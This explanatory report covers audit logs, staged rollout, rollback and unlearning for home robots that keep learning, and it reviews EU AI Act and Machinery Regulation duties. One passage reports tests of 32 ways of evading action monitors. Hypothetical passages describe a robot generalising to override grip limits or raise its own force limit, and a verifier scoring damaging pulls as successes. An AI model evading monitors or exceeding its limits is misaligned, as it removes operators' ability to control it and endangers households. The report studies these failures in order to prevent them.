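Attribution and model diffing both require developers to save the original trajectories, the verdicts and earlier versions of the weights while the robot is learning. Of the 435 works on agents with lasting memory that Ding and colleagues coded, 153 deal with provenance, the recorded origin of a memory or weight update. Only 27 describe any rollback, which for weights means restoring an earlier saved version, and none reports how often recovery worked or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues call these counts rough estimates, but they searched specifically for work on governance, so they probably didn't miss much of it.

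### The path of an update

Suppose the kitchen robot has just bent the drawer runner and the verifier has recorded a success. The simplest safeguard is to keep the new trajectory in the external store for some weeks before training can use it. The robot can still retrieve it as a note, and the owner may notice that the drawer has begun to stick. This delay catches only the damage that someone reports before it ends. The software could also wait until a grip has worked several times, which guards against lucky successes, such as when a spatula slipped free. Repeated successes don't help if the verifier makes the same mistake every time.

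Something other than the original verifier should then check the outcome. For a drawer, this could be a limit on motor current, which rises during a hard pull, or a person who opens the drawer and looks at the runners. People can check only a sample. If 5% of the accepted pulls bent a runner and someone inspects 20 of them, the chance of finding at least one bent runner is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A current limit can be applied to every pull, but it catches only the kind of damage its designer anticipated.

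The approved trajectories train an adapter that stays separate from the main model, as in PEAM. This limits how far an error can spread and makes the update easy to remove, but it doesn't make the lesson correct. Normal-looking training figures also don't show that the model has learned the lesson. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught language models about eight Python libraries, one at a time. Accuracy rose by about 10.7 points on the libraries the model knew least but only 2.7 on the one it already knew best, although the training loss fell normally there too.

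Developers need to test the new adapter on old skills and hazardous instructions as well as the new skill. Damage to old skills can be very uneven. After one of Liu and colleagues' models learned six tasks in sequence, its scores were 3.0 to 4.7 points lower on three standard tests and 13.7 points lower on a fourth, so a developer who ran only the first three would have missed most of the loss.

A fixed set of tests can also miss large changes. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, put 24 questions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two models from different companies, to see whether the answers would reveal that one had replaced the other. The models gave the same answer to every question. For the drawer robot, a test that records only whether each drawer opens will not detect the hard pull, so the test has to measure force.

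The next step is to release the new version of a skill in stages, which Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested on a simulated robot arm in *Governed Capability Evolution*. Their software first checks whether the rest of the system can still call the new version, whether the existing safety rules still cover it, whether its behaviour has drifted and whether the robot could still recover if it failed. The new version then runs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and afterwards in a shadow run, where it proposes movements while the old version stays in control.

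Over six rounds of upgrades, immediate replacement succeeded in 72.9% of tasks, but its rate of unsafe activations had reached 60% by the last round. The staged process succeeded in 67.4% of tasks and never activated an unsafe version. Its shadow run exposed 40% of the regressions that the sandbox had missed or could not show. But a physical arm can't follow two versions at once, so the shadow version has to run alongside it in a simulator. If the simulator doesn't include worn runners, the hard pull will look harmless.

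A version that passes can then do a small share of the real work, in what software engineers call a canary release. The trial may be too short to reveal rare damage. If the new version bends a runner once in 200 pulls on average, a trial of 100 pulls has a 61% chance of showing no damage. The developers would need about 600 pulls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the monitoring software can recognise a bent runner. If it relies on the original verifier, it will count the damage as success however long the trial lasts.

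The monitoring software can also crash during the trial, and a careless design would then leave the new version in control. In *ICAN-Deploy*, Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) describe software that withdraws the new version before reporting the error. They ran 100 canary releases on a simulated arm and also injected 50 crashes partway through releases.

When monitoring finds a problem, the software restores the old version. *Governed Capability Evolution* reports one of the few published recovery rates for robot software. Even in simulation, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which a new version's behaviour drifted after activation.

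### A record for one update

A technician who arrives weeks later can use only what the software recorded at the time. The table shows a record for a hypothetical update, in which the robot trained on the pull that bent the runner.

| Field | Entry for update 118 |
|---|---|
| Trajectories | 212 identifiers, each with a hash of its recording, including pull 4071 |
| Verdict on pull 4071 | Success |
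| Verifier | Camera model, version 4.2; confidence 0.93; judged from the last image |
| Selection score of pull 4071 | 0.88, with a cut-off of 0.80 |
| Rejected candidates | 61, each with its hash and the reason |
| Weight hashes | Before: 5e1c…; after: b407… |
| Training run | Code version, settings and random seed |
| Test results | 48 of 50 old tasks completed; 0 of 40 hazardous instructions carried out; pulling force not measured |
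| Approver | Name, date and time |
| Form served | Separate 16-bit adapter on a 4-bit main model, with a hash of the files as loaded |
| Previous record | Hash of the record for update 117 |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, so a technician can confirm that a recording or a set of weights is the original by comparing its hash with the one in the record. The hash doesn't reveal what the file contains, and a technician can't use it to restore a file that nobody kept.

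The rejected candidates belong in the record because the verifier may have been wrong about them too. If the developers later replace the verifier, they can judge those attempts again. The record might also show that the verifier rejected most of the gentle pulls and accepted the hard ones, which would explain much of the robot's habit of pulling hard.

The entry for the form served may look like a technicality, but *In-Cell Learning* shows why it is needed. In a 4-bit model, every weight that falls between two rounding boundaries gets the same code. Liu and colleagues trained language models so that each weight moved only within its boundaries:

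served weight = released weight + small offset

The offsets taught published 4-bit models 83% to 99% of a set of facts. Rounding the served weights again returned every constrained weight to its released code. Subtracting the offsets removed the new knowledge.

The researchers wanted this effect because it lets a developer update a model and still recover the exact certified file. But an auditor could then find identical 4-bit files on two robots that behave differently, because one also loads a file of offsets. The hash in the record therefore has to cover everything the robot loads. The same effect could erase a small correction when someone compresses the weights again, much as in PEAM's merging fault. Liu and colleagues worked with language models, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a robot.

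### Tracing a hard pull to a false success

In this invented incident, the robot recorded pull 4071 on 3 March. On 2 April, while running update 125, it pulled an oven drawer so hard that the handle came off. Its pulls had been normal at its last inspection, after update 109.

1. **Identify the weights.** The robot's action log contains the hash of the files it had loaded, which matches update 125. The technician now knows that nobody had swapped or recompressed the model since its release.
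2. **Find the update.** The habit could have started with any of the 16 updates from 110 to 125. The technician runs saved versions on the recorded camera images and compares how fast each one would pull. By testing the middle of the remaining range each time, the technician needs only four tests to find that the hard pull first appears in update 118. This assumes that the habit persisted once it had appeared.
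3. **List the suspects.** The record for update 118 names 212 trajectories, nine of which involve drawers. Attribution could rank them, but with nine it is quicker to look at each.
4. **Compare the verdict with the recording.** During pull 4071 the motor current rose to three times its usual level. The verifier had judged only the last image, in which the drawer looks open.
5. **Inspect the drawer.** One of its runners is bent, so pull 4071 was a false success.
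6. **Test the cause.** The developers restore the weights from before update 118 and repeat the training with the same settings and random seed, leaving out pull 4071. If the new version pulls gently, the false success probably caused the habit. If it still pulls hard, other trajectories contributed.
7. **Look for more.** The developers search the log for every drawer attempt that version 4.2 of the verifier had accepted. High motor current points to six more false successes in updates 119 to 125, after the robot had already begun to pull harder.

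The developers could not carry out the second step if they had kept only the newest weights, or the fourth step if they had kept only the verdicts. The record also shows that the update passed its tests because nobody had measured force.

### Making the history hard to rewrite

A manufacturer that faces a claim for damages has a reason to alter its log. A hash chain makes this harder, because each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

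h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ record_t)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later hash.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built such a ledger for small neural networks that learned two standard control tasks in simulation, keeping a pole upright on a moving cart (CartPole) and swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot). The ledger stores a hash of the weights before and after every training step, so it covers the sequence of weights as well as actions. A separate program repeated the recorded actions in the simulator and checked that each gave exactly the recorded result. All the hashes and replays matched across more than four million recorded steps and 14,400 weight updates.

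Liu then changed the reward in the first record of a copied CartPole log, and the checking program rejected the copy at that record. Liu left the later hashes unchanged, but someone who controls the whole log could recompute them to make the altered chain look valid. A manufacturer can guard against this by regularly giving the latest hash to an outside party, such as an insurer.

An early version of Liu's ledger hashed a note that had no effect on training, so two identical training runs could get different hashes. Liu corrected this by hashing only what affected the weights. The replay check is harder to transfer to robots because, unlike a simulator started from the same random seed, a real drawer with a bent runner does not repeat an event exactly.

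*Governable Individuals* extends the idea of a protected history to the robot's permissions. Qin and colleagues propose that the operator write a contract listing what the robot is for, what it may never do, which skills it has and who may update it. A hash of the contract serves as the robot's identity. The robot can learn freely within the contract, and its software adds each change to a signed history. Anything that would widen the contract needs the operator's signature and changes the hash. In one of their examples, which involves consolidation, "The glass shelf flexes, grip lower" is a harmless lesson, but generalising it to "override grip limits when uncertain" would go beyond what the operator had authorised.

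A monitor enforces the contract by checking what each action would affect. Qin and colleagues tried 32 ways of getting round such monitors in a software testbed. A monitor that checked only the names of actions let 75% of the attacks through, while one that traced the actions' effects blocked them all. They separately built robot software with most of the proposed functions, but say they know of no test that takes one robot through the whole process. They also say that nobody has solved how to trace effects for an unrestricted range of actions, and worry that operators will stop reading what they sign if they have to sign too often.

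The contract might not stop the hard pull. Opening drawers is part of the robot's job, so unless the operator had set a force limit, the new habit would stay within the contract and the identity hash would stay the same. In *ICAN-Deploy*, the hash covers the names of the robot's skills but deliberately leaves out their versions, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to certify the robot again after an update. The software logs version changes, but an inspector who checked only the identity hash would get the same result before and after update 118. The matching hash would show that nobody had changed the robot's declared limits, but not whether the robot still behaved as it did when the manufacturer certified it.

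*ICAN-Deploy*, *Governed Capability Evolution* and *Governable Individuals* are part of one research programme. They share several authors and build on the same software, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

A robot that keeps both notes and trained weights needs a history for each. *MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026) proposes an architecture that keeps temporary changes to a model's behaviour apart from its lasting memory, each with its own ledger and rollback. The system examines an event only after it ends, then prepares a candidate entry. A trusted program writes either the whole entry or nothing. A further list can record which versions of the two memories belong together. If a technician restored an old adapter on the drawer robot, that list would show that the store still contains notes from the hard pulls.

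Zou and Donz acknowledge that they have tested little of this. In controlled tests, the write process worked on all 300 records in each of three runs. They call the benefit of the full system "unvalidated" and the experiment on consolidating completed events "unexecuted".

### What Tu saved and what went missing

Tu kept such records in the reaching-arm study. Tu hashed the 2,791 training rounds and checked the hash before training, so there is recorded evidence that all four students learned from the same rounds. An earlier comparison of identifier lists had found 11 rounds, all from one attempt, that didn't belong in the set. Tu also hashed the store of 547 entries and confirmed after the tests that it hadn't changed. In the second experiment, where many entries had wrong success labels, Tu recorded the store's hash before and after correcting the labels.

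A step counter in the log let Tu correct for a problem nobody had planned for. The simulator reset the scene after 24 seconds, but the control software didn't detect the reset, so long attempts continued with the cube in a new place and some succeeded there. Tu used the counter to count only the successes from before the reset. The student trained on lessons and reasoning fell from 26 successes to 19, and the student with the retrieval store fell from 49 to 48, but the conclusions stayed the same.

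Another fault arose when a new version of a conversion tool rearranged the numbers in an adapter. File-format checks stopped the file from loading. If it had loaded, the robot would have run on scrambled weights, even though the training record showed no problem.

Other information is permanently lost because the software extracted the coordinates from each of the students' answers and discarded the text. Nobody can now check what lessons the students wrote or how often they made up their reasoning, which bears on whether the text influenced their movements. The recordings also lacked the cube's position before the first movement, so Tu couldn't verify, as planned, that attempts with and without retrieval began from identical scenes. As the registered plan required in that case, Tu used a statistical test that doesn't need matched pairs. The paired test led to the same conclusions.

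Saving the model's full answers is an obvious precaution and takes little space. The need to record the starting position was harder to foresee, because the random seed should have determined it. Tu has since added the starting position and seed to the recordings and plans to save the full answers in the next study. Tu has published the store and the two adapters used in the retrieval tests, but not the training metadata or some of the audit files, so outsiders can repeat only some of the checks.

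### A complete log and an unknown habit

A log shows what went into training, which is not the same as what the robot learned. For example, Liu extracted simple rules from each network's log, of the form "in this kind of situation, push left". Two CartPole networks had rules for 77 of the same situations, and the rules gave the same action in all 77. But on 10,000 new situations, the two networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Always predicting each network's most frequent action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

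Both logs were complete and valid, and the two networks shared 58% of all the rules drawn from them, but this overlap did not usefully predict whether the networks would behave alike. Liu therefore treats the integrity of a log and the behaviour of a network as separate properties that need separate tests. These were tiny networks with only two possible actions, and the rules grouped many different states together, so a better summary might predict more. But the record for update 118 has the same limitation, since it lists nine drawer attempts and contains nothing about oven doors.

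A log helps people choose experiments that show what an agent has learned, even though the objection is right that the log alone can't explain it. In the invented incident, the technician used the log to decide which versions to run and which pull to leave out of a repeat training run, and those experiments revealed the robot's habit. Without the log, the technician would have had to test drawers at random.

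A log is also only as accurate as the software that writes it. A hash chain can show that nobody altered a record later, but if the verifier wrongly reported a success, the chain will preserve that error.

### Repairing the weights

The developers now know that seven false successes in updates 118 to 125 taught the robot to pull too hard. They could respond in four ways, and would probably combine them.

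The fastest way to undo the change is to restore the weights from before update 118, but this also removes whatever else the robot learned in eight updates. Keeping old versions takes little storage if the robot learns through adapters. One of PEAM's adapters, with about 83 million parameters at 16 bits each, takes up 166 megabytes, so a year of weekly copies would need less than nine gigabytes. Full copies of a large model would need far more.

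Restoring old weights doesn't correct the training data. The robot kept recording attempts after update 118, and its new habit influenced them. If those attempts stay in the training pool with their original labels, the robot may learn the same habit again from the next update. The developers therefore have to judge every attempt since pull 4071 again.

They can also retrain from the saved weights, repeating the eight updates without the seven bad pulls. This preserves most of what the robot learned in the meantime and, like restoring the old weights, removes all direct influence of those pulls. But the result still differs from the robot that would have existed if pull 4071 had never happened. That robot would have had gentler habits and opened other drawers differently, and those attempts are missing from the data.

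Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. The developers can estimate how the bad examples shifted the weights, for instance with influence functions, and shift them back, or they can train the model briefly to make the unwanted movement less likely. The example with ten grip positions showed that such an estimate can be close for a single bad pull but gets worse when several pulls share a fault, as they do here. Suppressing a habit may also leave much of it in place, since VLAs that seemed to have lost a skill could recover it after a few training steps. The developers would have to test the repaired robot on real drawers, and again after the next few updates.

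The fourth response depends on the developers having kept the external entries after consolidation, because they relabel, inspect and retrain from those entries. Deleting the entries would save space, and the robot no longer needs them to act, but they also serve as a backup. If the technician removes the adapter altogether, the robot can still retrieve its notes about the other drawers. Tu's arm did about as well with its store and no adapter as with both.

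When experience is stored in both memory and weights, deleting or correcting a memory entry doesn't change the weights. Each entry should therefore list the weight updates that used it, so that anyone who changes the entry knows the weights still carry the old version. *Governable Individuals* adds that a deletion should leave a signed record, because otherwise a technician who deletes a bad lesson also deletes the evidence of what went wrong. With the record, an investigator can see that someone removed an entry, when and on whose authority, even though the content is gone.

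### Recordings from inside a home

A manufacturer needs recordings from inside the home to explain its robot's behaviour, and a more complete explanation requires knowing more about the household. Recordings from a kitchen show who lives there, what medicines are on the counter and when the house is empty. They also include visitors and children who never agreed to be recorded.

Some compromises have few drawbacks. The robot can keep its recordings at home and send the manufacturer only hashes, verdicts and test results. It can store motor current and joint positions for every attempt, since these reveal much less than video, and keep images only of the area around the drawer. In the invented incident, the motor current alone would have pointed to pull 4071.

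Deleting video early rules out some ways to investigate and correct a mistake. Thirty days passed between pull 4071 and the broken handle. If the robot had deleted its video after two weeks, the technician would still have had the hash, the verdict and the motor current, and the developers could still have restored the old weights. But nobody could have run a better camera model over the images, ranked the pulls by attribution or repeated the training without the bad pull, because all three require the video.

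A resident may also ask the manufacturer to delete recordings. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances and requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. With an external store, the software can delete the entries and anything derived from them. If the developers have already trained an adapter on the recordings, deleting the files isn't enough. They must also restore the weights from before that training or retrain without the recordings, which is possible only if they still have the rest of the training data. This is a practical reason to keep household experience in the store unless training on it brings a clear benefit.

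### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 generally require the companies that provide and use the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't prescribe a record like the one for update 118, but a manufacturer whose agent keeps learning would find it hard to recognise a substantial modification without something similar.

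Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. The Act calls these feedback loops. A false success that becomes a training example seems to fit this description, although the article refers to biased outputs and doesn't mention verifiers.

In one version of Liu's experiments, the software created such a loop by forcing a CartPole network to follow rules drawn from the network's earlier behaviour, then drawing new rules from what the network did next. By the end, 68% of the observations behind the rules came from actions that the rules had forced. The software never withdrew a rule in eight training runs, because the network could no longer do anything to contradict one.

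These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The political agreement behind the amendment also exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements and has the European Commission add AI rules under machinery law instead. A robot that counts as machinery may therefore never fall directly under Articles 12 and 15.

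The Machinery Regulation, numbered 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Its safety requirements, in Annex III, include several that matter for a learning robot:

- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard.
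- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these data remain available for a year.
- A log must show which versions of the safety software someone has uploaded, and remain available for five years after each upload.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

The regulation says both kinds of record may be used only to show compliance when an authority asks, which gives households some protection. It excludes some household appliances, so a kitchen robot might fall under other product rules.

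The recording duties concern safety functions. Software that stops the arm when it meets too much resistance performs a safety function, but the skill of opening a drawer probably doesn't. If the robot learned to raise its own force limit, the regulation would forbid the change where it could create a hazard. But if it learned to pull harder within the limit, the manufacturer could follow the recording rules and still have no record connecting the habit to pull 4071.
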